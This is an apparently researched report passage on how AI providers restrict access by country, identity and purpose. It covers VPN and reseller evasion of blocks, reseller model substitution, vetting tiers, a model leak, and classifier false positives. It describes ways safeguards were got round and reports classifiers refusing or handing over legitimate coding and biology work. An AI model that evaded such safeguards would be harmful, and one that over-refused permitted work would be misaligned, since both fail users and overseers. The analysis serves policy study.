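The 50% figure is uncertain because releases are rare, and the estimate is consistent with a fall of anywhere from about 10% to 90%. The researchers found no significant fall in three broader measures of activity, and none at all among users who listed no organisation.

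The researchers had better evidence that people looked for ways around the ban. They used a synthetic control, which estimates from other countries how Italy would have looked without the ban. On Monday 3 April, the first working day after the ban began, Google searches about VPNs were 52.2 percentage points above that estimate. The effect faded over the next three days and averaged 20.6 points over the week. Google reports searches on a relative scale, so these figures don't measure the share of Italians who searched for a VPN. Use of one part of Tor, a network that hides its users' addresses, rose by about 9%. The researchers had no daily data on actual VPN use.

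A year later they replaced the paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which covers over 36,000 users and adds Spain to the comparison. The 50% fall does not appear in it. Overall output did not change significantly, although Italian users resolved fewer reported problems in their code. Less experienced users became about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two working days, and project owners accepted more of their code. The researchers think ChatGPT had been giving beginners wrong answers that they failed to spot.

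Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached a different conclusion by looking at a longer period. They analysed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after it. During the ban, Italian developers' productivity, measured by the code and projects they contributed, was 6.4% lower than it would otherwise have been (95% interval roughly 2% to 10%). It was about 8% lower in the first week, close to normal in the second and third, and about 7% lower in the fourth.

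The two teams disagree most about beginners. Bonabi and colleagues found that productivity fell by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky found gains among less experienced users. Differences in definition and measurement may explain some of this. Kreitmeir and Raschky classed about half of all users as less experienced and recorded only whether a user produced anything on a given day, while Bonabi and colleagues measured how much. The longer study is the better guide to the effects of a lasting block, since four working days are too few to show how people adapt.

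Bonabi and colleagues also checked whether VPN use had distorted their results. They repeated the analysis using only the first week of the ban, assuming that few people would have started using a VPN by then, and got similar results. That assumption is doubtful, because Kreitmeir and Raschky found that VPN searches peaked on the first working day. But VPN use would have hidden part of the ban's effect, so the true effect of losing ChatGPT was probably larger than 6.4%.

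Even a ban that many people could get round therefore seems to have reduced how much work Italian developers got done. Most were ordinary programmers doing legitimate things, so the loss counts as overblocking. People who lose access today have more alternatives than Italians did during the ban. Bonabi and colleagues point out that Google's Bard did not launch in the European Union until July 2023, and Anthropic's Claude did not launch in Europe until May 2024.

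### Tighter enforcement since 2024

OpenAI's early checks left gaps, particularly for software using the API. Bao and colleagues report that the company kept detecting API traffic from China and took further measures on 9 July 2024 to block traffic from unsupported countries. The data in their preprint end in March 2024, so they cannot show whether the new measures worked.

Anthropic gave more recent figures in the prospectus for its public share offering. According to TMTPost's *Claude封号简史*, a Chinese article on the history of Claude bans, the company attributed 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 to customers it later determined had broken its usage policy or commercial terms. On revenue of about $33 billion, that is $1.65 billion to $2.31 billion.

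This figure includes customers who broke other rules and leaves out anyone Anthropic had not caught, so it does not measure how much revenue came from blocked countries. It does show that a provider can serve a large amount of forbidden use before it finds out.

TMTPost also describes a Chinese user who kept a Claude account for more than a year, at first writing only in English to avoid attention. Anthropic closed the account because its system classified the user as under 18.

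### What resellers provide

People in blocked countries can also buy access from a third party. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies "shadow APIs", services that sell access to well-known models in restricted regions, using the seller's own credentials and without disclosing where the answers come from. OpenAI and Anthropic forbid this kind of resale, and the sellers also violate Chinese regulations.

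The researchers first looked at papers with public code from two AI conferences in 2024. They found 92 projects that used a commercial language model through an API, and 21 of these used at least one shadow API. A wider search found 17 services used in 187 papers by December 2025. Peer-reviewed conferences and journals had accepted 116 of these papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some of the models is restricted.

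Buyers know little about who they are dealing with. Individuals without a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and only one service had a valid company registration. Four of the 17 had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

Between September and December 2025, the researchers tested three of the more popular services. They bought access to eight models from each and compared the models' answers with those from the official providers.

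The worst result was for Google's Gemini-2.5-flash on questions from the US medical licensing exam. The official version answered 83.82% correctly, while the versions from all three resellers scored about 37%. On a legal test, the resellers' versions of the same model scored 40 to 43 points lower than the official one. A doctor or patient who relied on one of these services could get many more wrong answers than they would expect from the model's name.

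GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-Chat did better, giving the same answers as the official versions on 81% to 97% of the medical and legal questions. On science and mathematics tests, the three resellers were on average 2.6, 6.5 and 9.8 points less accurate than the official providers.

The researchers also tried to identify the models behind the services. They used a tool that sends a model a set of questions and compares its answers with those of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the answers matched a different model from the one advertised. In tests on known models, the tool raised a false alarm 3% of the time, so false alarms should account for no more than about one of the 11.

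A model that fails an identity test is not always worse than the one advertised, though. Four of the 11 cases involved models from DeepSeek, which Chinese users can get without a reseller. Of the seven involving American models, three matched a small Chinese open-weight model, two of them sold as GPT-5. The other four matched a newer or larger model from the same company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini.

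Passing the test does not guarantee quality either. Gemini-2.5-flash matched its own fingerprint at all three resellers, even though its medical score had fallen sharply. The researchers suspect that the resellers made the model reason less before answering, which would save money. The three scores were almost identical, so the resellers may have shared a supplier or a setting, but the researchers could not establish the cause.

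Paying more does not protect buyers, because the researchers found no relationship between price and loss of accuracy. One reseller charged about seven times the official price for an older Gemini model, and another sold what appeared to be a small open-weight model at 9% above the official price of GPT-4o-mini.

These results cover three services over a few months, and the other 14 may be better or worse. They do show that resellers were still operating more than a year after OpenAI tightened its block. People have got past country blocks, but they often received something worse than the official product, without being able to tell.

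### Whether a leaky block is still worthwhile

Supporters of country blocks can reply that an imperfect block can partly succeed if it makes access more expensive, less reliable and less useful. Police accept the same reasoning about locks, which deter many burglars without stopping all of them.

Country blocks can have some effect. The Chinese students without a VPN did not use ChatGPT, and Italian developers got less done during the ban. The lower quality of resold models could also make misuse less harmful. When Zhang and colleagues tried to trick Gemini-2.5-flash into answering dangerous requests, the resold versions gave less harmful answers than the official one. With GPT-5-mini, however, one reseller's version scored twice as high for harmfulness as the official model under one type of attack, although both scores were very low.

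The argument is weaker for customers who use resellers to save money. Zhang and colleagues describe a market that attracts customers partly with discounts, because official prices are high for students and individual researchers. Some of these customers might use a reseller even if no block existed, because it may be cheaper.

Whether a leaky block succeeds also depends on its purpose. If a government or company wants to slow the general adoption of a technology in a rival country, keeping out casual users and inconveniencing everyone else partly does that. But casual users hardly matter if the purpose is to prevent a few serious attacks. A well-funded criminal group can afford to try several resellers, compare the models' answers and keep the best one, while people who lack the time or skill to check are the most likely to end up with a bad model.

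Substitутes limit the benefit further. In the earlier example of the hacking-capable model, suppose resold access is poor enough to halve the harm done through evasion. The share of harm averted rises only from about 20% to 24%, because 60% of the harm that the restriction then blocks is done through other models instead.

Poor resold models also harm people who never tried to get around a country block. A scientist may cite a result attributed to GPT-5 that came from a much smaller model. Zhang and colleagues estimate that if 30% of the 187 papers needed new experiments, the direct cost would be between $115,000 and $140,000. This sum is small and only an illustration, but it leaves out later work that builds on the wrong results.

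Resale also makes it harder for the provider to monitor users and cut off those who misuse the model. A reseller may send requests from hundreds of customers through a single account. If one customer is planning an attack, the provider can close the reseller's account, but it may never learn who the attacker was, and the attacker can move to another reseller.

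## Restricting a model to verified people and organisations

A provider can run a know-your-customer check to find out who is behind an account. AI companies have built their most elaborate checks for models that are good at hacking.

### What the check can establish

For an individual, the check usually starts with an identity document. Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, describes the check OpenAI used in the early months of Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for security professionals. Applicants photographed a government-issued ID, and the company Persona processed the picture. A good check of this kind shows that the document is genuine and that the applicant is probably its owner.

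Proof of employment has to come from somewhere else, such as a work email address or the employer. Any employee can start a company's application to OpenAI, for example, but an administrator has to approve and submit it. To check who owns a company, the provider can consult company registers and filings, which are more complete in some countries than in others.

Verification does not reveal what a customer intends to do. A security tester with a valid passport and a good job may still be planning a theft. If one in every 1,000 qualified applicants is planning one, a provider that approves 5,000 applicants will let in about five such people, however closely it examines their documents, because the documents are genuine.

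The check also reflects the customer's circumstances only on the day it is done. An approved employee may later fall out with their employer, or the firm may change owners. The check identifies the account holder, who may not be the person using the model.

Even so, the check makes misuse riskier. Someone who attacks a company from an account in their own name gives investigators a suspect, and a provider that bans a verified person can recognise them if they apply again. A careful criminal will want somebody else's identity or account, which takes some effort to get. The provider still needs other controls on what customers do after it has approved them.

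### Companies owned from unsupported regions

Anthropic's ownership rule of September 2025 targeted the foreign subsidiaries through which Chinese companies were using Claude. Location checks could not keep these subsidiaries out, because their staff could be in a permitted country, with genuine local phone numbers and bank cards.

Anthropic was worried about who controlled the subsidiaries. It argued that the law in countries such as China can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, regardless of where they operate or what their staff want. It also feared that these companies would use Claude to build services for foreign militaries, or distil it to improve competing models.

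The rule bars any organisation whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported region, and the 50% line is only the clearest case. A fixed percentage is easy to apply, since a compliance officer can often check it against a list of shareholders, but owners also know what they have to stay below. They can hold slightly less than half, divide the shares among several friendly holders, or put them in another person's name. A minority investor may also control a firm through contracts, loans or seats on the board.

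Indirect stakes can be ambiguous even when nobody hides them. Suppose a Chinese company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The Chinese company can outvote the other owners at both levels, but multiplying the stakes gives it 36% of the software firm. Anthropic's broader test of control would cover this firm. Whether the 50% line would cover it depends on how Anthropic counts indirect stakes, which the announcement left open.

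A lower threshold, such as 25%, would catch more cases of disguised control, but it would also exclude more firms whose foreign investors take no part in running them. Even a 50% threshold blocks some harmless uses. For example, if a Chinese group buys 51% of a European furniture maker, the firm's accounts department loses access to Claude even if it used the model only for invoices.

### OpenAI's tiers from February to August 2026

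OpenAI has changed the rules of Trusted Access for Cyber several times since the pilot began in February 2026. The company launched it alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, then its most capable model for security work. Under the original rules, individuals who verified their identity would encounter the default safeguards less often, and security teams that needed a more permissive model could apply to an invitation-only programme.

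In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced an expansion of the company's trusted access programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, with new tiers for people willing to do more to prove that they were defenders. Members of the highest tiers could get GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that refused less and could analyse compiled software without its source code, which helps people work out what a suspicious program does. OpenAI first offered the model to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers.

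OpenAI also warned that these customers might not get "zero data retention", a setting under which it doesn't keep their requests or the model's answers. Many security firms want this setting because they handle confidential code. But an identity check can't show what a customer does later, so OpenAI wanted to be able to see how people used its more permissive models.

By May OpenAI offered three levels of access: ordinary GPT-5.5, GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access, and GPT-5.5-Cyber, a preview for defenders of critical infrastructure. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates the differences with two requests. The first is for a working demonstration of a published flaw in web software. Ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and suggests something safer, such as a tool that checks whether a system is affected, but GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access gives verified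 users the demonstration. The second is to try the attack on a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access refuses, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes the attack and tries it on a local test system.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. The top tier therefore restricted access to a more permissive model more than to a more capable one. Anyone who used prompts to get past ordinary GPT-5.5's refusals would have got much the same help without vetting.

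In August the company reorganised the programme under Daybreak, its range of security products, with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue gave approved defenders the general model GPT-5.6 Sol without the separate screening that blocks some security requests. Red added GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to be both better at some hacking tasks and more willing to do them.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each version responded to a set of advanced requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack or getting past a login:

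| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary access | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

Blue made almost no difference on this test, but the test leaves out the routine work Blue is for, such as reviewing code and investigating incidents. GPT-5.6-Cyber refuses only one advanced request in 20, so once a customer has Red access, OpenAI has to rely mostly on its vetting and monitoring to prevent misuse.

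Many defenders had wanted fewer refusals. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that the leading companies' models were refusing their requests at high rates. Security specialists had also told OpenAI's researchers that GPT-5.5-Cyber kept refusing their requests.

### What each tier requires now

By late November 2026 the programme had more tiers. OpenAI lists what each tier unlocks and, in its troubleshooting guide, what individuals have to prove.

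| Access | What the applicant must show | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Nothing beyond an ordinary account | General models with standard safeguards |
| Daybreak Blue, individual | Identity, age of at least 18, a paid plan and a hardware security key | Fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and earlier models |
| Daybreak Blue, organisation | An application from an administrator; OpenAI may ask about the organisation's security work and plans | The same as for individuals |
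| Daybreak Red | Approval as a business or enterprise | Fewer refusals on newer models too, including GPT-6.2 Astra, and access to GPT-5.6 Cyber |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Daybreak Red, separate approval for the model, a verified security set-up and approved network addresses | GPT-6 Cyber |

A hardware security key is a small device that the user needs to sign in. OpenAI accepts only keys that store the login secret in a way nobody can copy, and individuals can lose their approval if they remove the key from their account. Requiring a key makes a stolen password much less useful, but an approved user can still lend someone the key, or sign in and let a friend use the computer.

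To help enforce its limits on who may use GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also restricts where requests may come from. It rejects requests from any network address that isn't on the customer's approved list, even if they include a valid key, as OpenAI's *IP allowlist* explains. A thief who copies a company's key would also have to send requests from one of its approved addresses.

Individual defenders now have to prove more than they did in the spring, and they get less in return. In May, a verified individual got fewer refusals on GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best general model. In November, the same person got fewer refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but usually not on the newer GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 models or on GPT-6 Astra. Someone working alone can't normally apply for Red. OpenAI makes some exceptions, and it is working on extending reduced refusals on Astra to Blue.

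OpenAI has a reason to be stricter with Astra, which was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). At that level, a model with the right tools can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released Astra widely, with safeguards. It also trained the model to refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high-risk, so an account can lose permissions as well as gain them.

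Approved customers may use Daybreak only for their own security work, on systems they own or have permission to test. They may not resell access or build it into a product for outsiders. However, Axios reported in August that companies including IBM, Cisco and CrowdStrike could put the models into their security products and services through a separate route. Small firms can benefit from the models this way without going through OpenAI's vetting, but OpenAI has to trust its partners to notice if a customer misuses the models.

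### Anthropic's short list

Anthropic took a narrower approach in April 2026 with *Project Glasswing*. It gave about 40 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities, so that they could secure their software. According to *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities.

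Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum reached the model without authorisation on the day Anthropic announced its plan to restrict access. One of them was reportedly a contractor for Anthropic, whose access helped the group get in. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems.

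The security of a restricted list depends on the least secure party with access, including contractors and suppliers who are not named on the list. David Lindner, security chief of the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people at the 40 companies probably had access, which made a leak almost inevitable. He also concluded that China must already have gained access, but offered no evidence beyond the forum group's success. The group reportedly had not used the model for cyberattacks.

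Some arithmetic shows why Lindner wasn't surprised. Suppose each organisation has a 2% chance of letting an outsider in over some period, independently of the others. With 40 organisations, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. With 300 it is over 99%, and the provider should expect about six leaks. The 2% is invented, and the real chance may vary greatly with an organisation's security and number of employees. But leaks become more likely as the list grows, whatever the exact figure, so a provider with a long list has to assume that an outsider will get in and plan for it.

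### The case for each approach

OpenAI presented its April expansion as a matter of fairness as well as safety. The company did not consider it "practical or appropriate" to decide centrally who gets to defend themselves, and preferred objective criteria such as identity checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users*, Fouad Matin, a security researcher at the company, told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

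Giving a model to only a few organisations can still protect many people without access to it. If Mozilla fixes a flaw in Firefox, everyone who installs the update is safer, including people outside Glasswing. A few dozen companies make much of the software the world uses, so giving them the model first may prevent more harm per user admitted than any other choice.

But much of what an attacker can exploit is outside those companies' control. A hospital may have connected its systems badly, or may depend on a program somebody wrote for it 15 years ago, and no update from Microsoft will fix either problem. The hospital's staff, or a firm they hire, have to find the problem, and they can do so faster with a good model.

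How much a head start helps also depends on what the next model finds. In November, OpenAI said its researchers had used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model*). Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws only seven months earlier. Some of the 81 may be in code written since then, but finding so many suggests that one round of privileged access leaves serious flaws undiscovered, even in a well-staffed project.

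The researchers also used GPT-6 Cyber to build working attacks on 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that many servers run. Of these flaws, 588 were previously unknown. Each attack could let someone with an ordinary account on a machine take full control of it. The researchers built attacks on more than five times as many flaws as in OpenAI's July study with GPT-5.6 Sol.

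Supporters of either approach can use these results. They show how much damage an unvetted customer could do with the model, which is a reason to keep the list short. But they also show how many flaws anyone with a comparable model could find, which is a reason to get it to more defenders quickly. The second reason matters more if rivals are likely to release something similar within months, because a short list then delays attackers only briefly and leaves many defenders without the model during that time.

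The two companies' policies have since become more alike. At launch, OpenAI limited GPT-6 Cyber to a small group of approved Red customers and planned to extend it to all Red customers over the following weeks. In late November the model still required separate approval. Anthropic, according to Shao, uses Glasswing to give vetted users capabilities that its public models might block. Google's Fairwind Program similarly lets vetted defenders use its Gemini 4 Argon model without the usual guardrails on hacking.

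OpenAI's criteria for deciding how much access to give are partly subjective. It considers identity and risk, but also the applicant's ability to strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. A large security vendor will find that easier to show than a two-person firm, even if both are honest and competent.

### Who is left out

Small organisations are most at risk when only a short list of verified users can access a model. Lindner expects AI-assisted attacks to hit them disproportionately, because they may not be able to keep up. They are also less likely to have a security team that could use a powerful model well if given access.

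Open-source maintainers look after free software that large companies build into their products, often with little money or help. O'Shei (2026) argues in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that vetted access protects companies that can afford the right contracts, while the volunteers behind their software are "on the receiving end" of automated discovery tools. A maintainer may get many reports from people who have a better model than the maintainer does, and still have to work out which ones matter.

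A developer can help maintainers without giving them the model. OpenAI and the security firm Trail of Bits run a project in which experts check the model's findings and develop fixes, and the maintainers decide what to accept. OpenAI's *Daybreak* reports 65 open-source projects under review, with 1,885 issues identified, 661 patches produced and 458 accepted. Maintainers have accepted about 69% of the patches, which suggests that most were useful. But the patches amount to only about a third of the issues. Some of the remaining issues may be false alarms or duplicates, and others may be real flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

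Such projects depend on how much the provider is willing to give and what it chooses to protect. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for defenders of essential services. State and local governments, community banks, nonprofits and open-source maintainers can register for help. OpenAI has offered the subsidised access for six months, but attackers will keep looking for flaws after it ends.

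Governments have had uneven access too. In April, Axios reported that OpenAI was not yet offering GPT-5.4-Cyber to US government agencies for their own use. OpenAI did give the model to the American and British government institutes that evaluate AI models, so they could test its capabilities and safeguards. By November the company was supplying security models to NATO's communications agency, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*, and governments could apply for Daybreak directly.

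Daybreak is still unavailable in some regions. A hospital there faces the same attackers as a hospital in Ohio, but its staff can't get the same tools. Excluding such hospitals may be sensible if the provider cannot reliably verify identities in their country, but it leaves some potential victims with weaker defences.

### Missing figures on errors and misuse

Judging any of these programmes properly would require knowing at least how many genuine defenders the provider turns away, how many users later lose access, and how many verified users misuse the model. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published any of these figures. The revenue that Anthropic attributed to rule-breaking customers covers its whole business, so it can't be used to assess Glasswing in particular.

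According to OpenAI's troubleshooting guide, a technical fault at some point affected the verification of individual Blue users. After fixing it, OpenAI removed access from the affected accounts, apologised and invited their owners to reapply, without promising approval. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected or what went wrong, so the fault may have let in people who should have failed the check, or caused trouble for people who should have passed.

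People who fail OpenAI's verification may get another attempt, but support staff cannot overrule the decision or explain the checks behind it. This secrecy makes it harder for impostors to learn how to pass, but an honest security researcher with an unusual name or an old passport may never find out why the system rejected them.

Misuse is harder still to measure. Suppose OpenAI announced that it had caught only three verified users misusing the model in a year. That could mean that its vetting was excellent or that its monitoring was poor. A security tester who attacks a company without permission can send much the same requests as one the company hired, and unless OpenAI checks with the company, it may have only the tester's word that the attack was authorised.

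## Restricting what a model may be used for

A provider can use a network address to estimate where a user is and a passport to check who they are, but no record shows what the user plans to do with an answer. The provider has to rely on the user's promise about how they will use the model, infer their purpose from the conversation, or offer a product that can do only one thing.

### Why purpose is the hardest boundary to check

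The same request can serve attack or defence. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. To develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, they isolated parts of a snake venom that make blood pressure crash. Anthropic gives both examples in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) and warns that sophisticated attackers know how to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. A user can explain why they are asking, but a false explanation is easy to give and the provider usually can't check it.

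A user can also split a harmful task into parts that look innocent. A burglar might ask one person about a lock, another about an alarm and a third about when the owners go on holiday, and none of them would have much reason to worry. A provider is better placed because it can see the whole conversation. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations about self-harm and violence in which the user's intent could be clear from the whole conversation but usually not from any single message. Checking whole conversations doesn't help if the user spreads the questions over several accounts or several companies' models.

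### Policies, classifiers and single-task products

A *usage policy* is the part of the contract that lists what customers may not do. It is easy to write, can prohibit uses that no software could detect, and gives the provider grounds to close an account or sue. But it restrains only customers who keep their word or fear getting caught.

Anthropic's terms already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In June 2026, the company also added classifiers that block some work on building advanced AI models. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the classifiers were meant to avoid helping the developers most willing to break the terms.

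A classifier applies to every user, including those who lie about their plans. But it assesses only the text, so a chemistry teacher and a poisoner who type the same words get the same result.

With a single-task product, the provider decides in advance what the model will do. Claude Security scans a customer's code for vulnerabilities and suggests patches for a person to review. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, it has run on a Mythos model since September 2026, so customers benefit from the model's skill at this task without general access to it. However, the product is no use for other tasks, and an attacker could still submit someone else's code to find vulnerabilities in it.

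### How Claude Fable 5 sorts requests

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model, but Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. The classifiers screen for hacking, biology and chemistry, distillation, and the development of advanced AI models.

Screening for hacking has two steps. First, a *probe*, a small program that examines the numbers the model computes as it runs, checks all traffic. If the probe flags an exchange as suspicious, a separate language model trained as a classifier checks it too, and the system combines the two results to decide whether to block it. The probe takes little extra computation because the model has already computed the numbers, and most traffic never reaches the classifier, which takes more.

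Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) divides requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. An ambiguous request, such as one to find vulnerabilities, is clearly about security but could be defensive. A request to build a chain of exploits is harmful. At launch the classifiers blocked ambiguous and harmful requests, along with a band of probably benign ones that Anthropic calls the *safety margin*.

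Anthropic allows a margin for error by blocking some harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones get through by mistake. Users can sometimes trick a classifier into missing a request, but when the margin is wide, a small error usually reveals only harmless material.

Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. It prioritized catching harmful requests over letting benign ones through so it could release the model sooner, and it planned to make the classifiers more precise later.

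When a classifier blocks a request in one of Anthropic's apps, a weaker Claude model answers instead and the user sees a notice. Hacking requests go to Opus 4.8 and biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. Software that uses the API gets a refusal unless its developer has set it up to pass blocked requests to another model.

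A user whose harmless request is handed over by mistake still gets an answer, though perhaps a worse one. The hand-over limits harm only if the weaker model is much less dangerous. In a test of building attacks on the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%, so for this task the hand-over withholds a great deal of capability. Newer Opus models need classifiers too, and Anthropic has Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 hand some hacking requests down to Opus 4.8.

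Anthropic also tested Fable's classifiers on a benchmark in which the model tries to exploit known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. The classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns, so the model had often been working for a while before the system intervened. These attempts were openly hostile, and disguised ones might take longer to detect.

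### Why most blocked requests may be legitimate

Harmful requests are rare, so most of the requests that even an accurate classifier blocks can be legitimate. Suppose 1,000 out of a million requests are harmful, and a classifier blocks 99% of the harmful ones and 2% of the rest. It blocks 990 harmful requests and 19,980 legitimate ones, so about 95% of the requests it blocks are legitimate.

This is the *base-rate problem*, named after the base rate, which here is the share of all requests that are harmful. If *p* is that share, *c* the share of harmful requests that the classifier catches, and *b* the share of legitimate requests that it blocks, then:

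legitimate share of blocks = *b*(1 − *p*) / [*b*(1 − *p*) + *cp*]

Suppose the provider makes the classifier less strict, so that it catches 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.2% of the rest. It then stops 900 harmful requests and 1,998 legitimate ones. The strict setting stops 90 more harmful requests but also blocks 17,982 more legitimate ones, or about 200 for each additional harmful request stopped.

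Whether a restriction is worth its effect on legitimate users depends on the harm it prevents. Giving 200 biology students a slightly worse answer is easy to justify if it stops a request that could contribute to an epidemic, but hard to justify if it stops only one more spam email.

Real classifiers can be much more precise than the one in the example. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system designed to detect requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It flagged 0.05% of real user traffic, compared with 0.38% for the previous version. Even if every flag were a mistake, it would wrongly block 500 of every million requests, far fewer than the 19,980 in the example.

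The base-rate problem remains, however. If only ten of those million requests were harmful and the classifier caught them all, 490 of the 500 blocks, or 98%, would still be mistakes. Most users also never raise the subject of weapons, whereas a classifier for hacking has to deal with programmers who routinely discuss bugs and passwords.

Figures for Fable 5 are harder to compare because they are given per session, and a session can contain many requests. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* reported that Anthropic put the hand-over rate at under 5% of sessions at launch. If every session had 20 requests, each with an independent 0.25% chance of triggering a hand-over, about 5% of sessions would have at least one.

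Outside testers found higher rates. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Fable handed over about 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, in tests by the company Artificial Analysis. Another tester, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Benchmarks contain more difficult science than ordinary conversations do, so the 8% probably overstates the rate for a typical user. But a biologist or security specialist may have found Fable of little use in their own field, even if fewer than 5% of all sessions were affected.

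None of these figures is a false-positive rate. Calculating one would require sorting the requests into harmful and legitimate. Anthropic has published percentage reductions in mistaken blocks but does not appear to have published the rate itself.

### What the safety margin has cost users

Anthropic deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. The company expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but thought the alternative was to withhold the whole model for weeks or months while it improved the classifier. Lawyers and accountants could use Fable in the meantime, and biologists could still use Opus.

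In July, Anthropic tightened its limits on hacking by adding a classifier to block a reported bypass of Fable's safeguards. The classifier blocked that technique in over 99% of cases, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. it-daily's *False Positives* described how people programming in C, C++ and Rust had requests blocked or handed over to another model when files contained words such as "security", "hook" or "unsafe", which is an ordinary keyword in Rust. In one case, Fable would not look for unused lines of code without first switching to Opus.

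Users can trigger a block without typing anything suspicious, because the classifiers also check files, search results and the model's memory of earlier conversations. To disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, Anthropic charges for requests that its biology, distillation and AI-development classifiers block before the model has answered. It doesn't charge for hacking requests blocked at that stage.

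In August Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules with advice from experts, described permitted uses in more detail, and retrained the classifier. In the company's testing, biology-related hand-overs fell by about 85%. Fable could now help people interpret laboratory results or understand symptoms, and give doctors more support. It still handed over requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic did not consider it usable for professional biology research or drug development.

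With Fable 5.1, released in September, the hacking safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session for users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. This was partly because Anthropic now let Fable look for vulnerabilities, which it had earlier treated as ambiguous. Anthropic still handed over requests to write exploits, test a system's defences by attacking it, or scan compiled programs for flaws.

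These reductions show that the original margin blocked a lot of use that Anthropic later decided to allow, but not how many harmful requests the new classifiers miss. Anthropic checked that the revised biology classifier still generally blocked harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gave no before-and-after figures for this.

OpenAI has had to make similar compromises. *Path to Astra* (2026) warned that the company's safety checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including tasks with no obvious connection to security.

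A provider could reduce mistaken blocks by hiding its safeguards, but users would then not know when they were getting restricted help. Anthropic at first made Fable's restriction on AI development invisible. In a statement quoted by Willison, the company explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because people can probe it for weaknesses, while an invisible one can be narrower and block fewer legitimate requests. After criticism, Anthropic called this the wrong trade-off and made the hand-overs visible.

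### Combining purpose with identity

The provider can also apply different rules to different people. Suppose verified security professionals send 100,000 of the million requests in the earlier example, including 10 of the 1,000 harmful ones. Because they often discuss hacking, they also receive 15,000 of the 19,980 wrongful blocks. The table shows the effect of exempting them from the classifier.

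| Policy | Harmful requests stopped | Legitimate requests blocked | Legitimate share of blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict classifier for everyone | 990 | 19,980 | 95% |
| Less strict classifier for everyone | 900 | 1,998 | 69% |
| Strict classifier, verified professionals exempt | 980 | 4,980 | 84% |

The exemption removes three-quarters of the wrongful blocks and lets through about 10 more harmful requests. The less strict classifier removes more wrongful blocks but lets through 90 more harmful requests. Most of the requests the provider blocks are still legitimate under either policy.

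The exemption works well in this invented example because verified users are ten times less likely than average to send a harmful request. It would work much less well if criminals could easily pass the check. The 10 harmful requests might also do more damage than most, since a professional knows how to use the answers.

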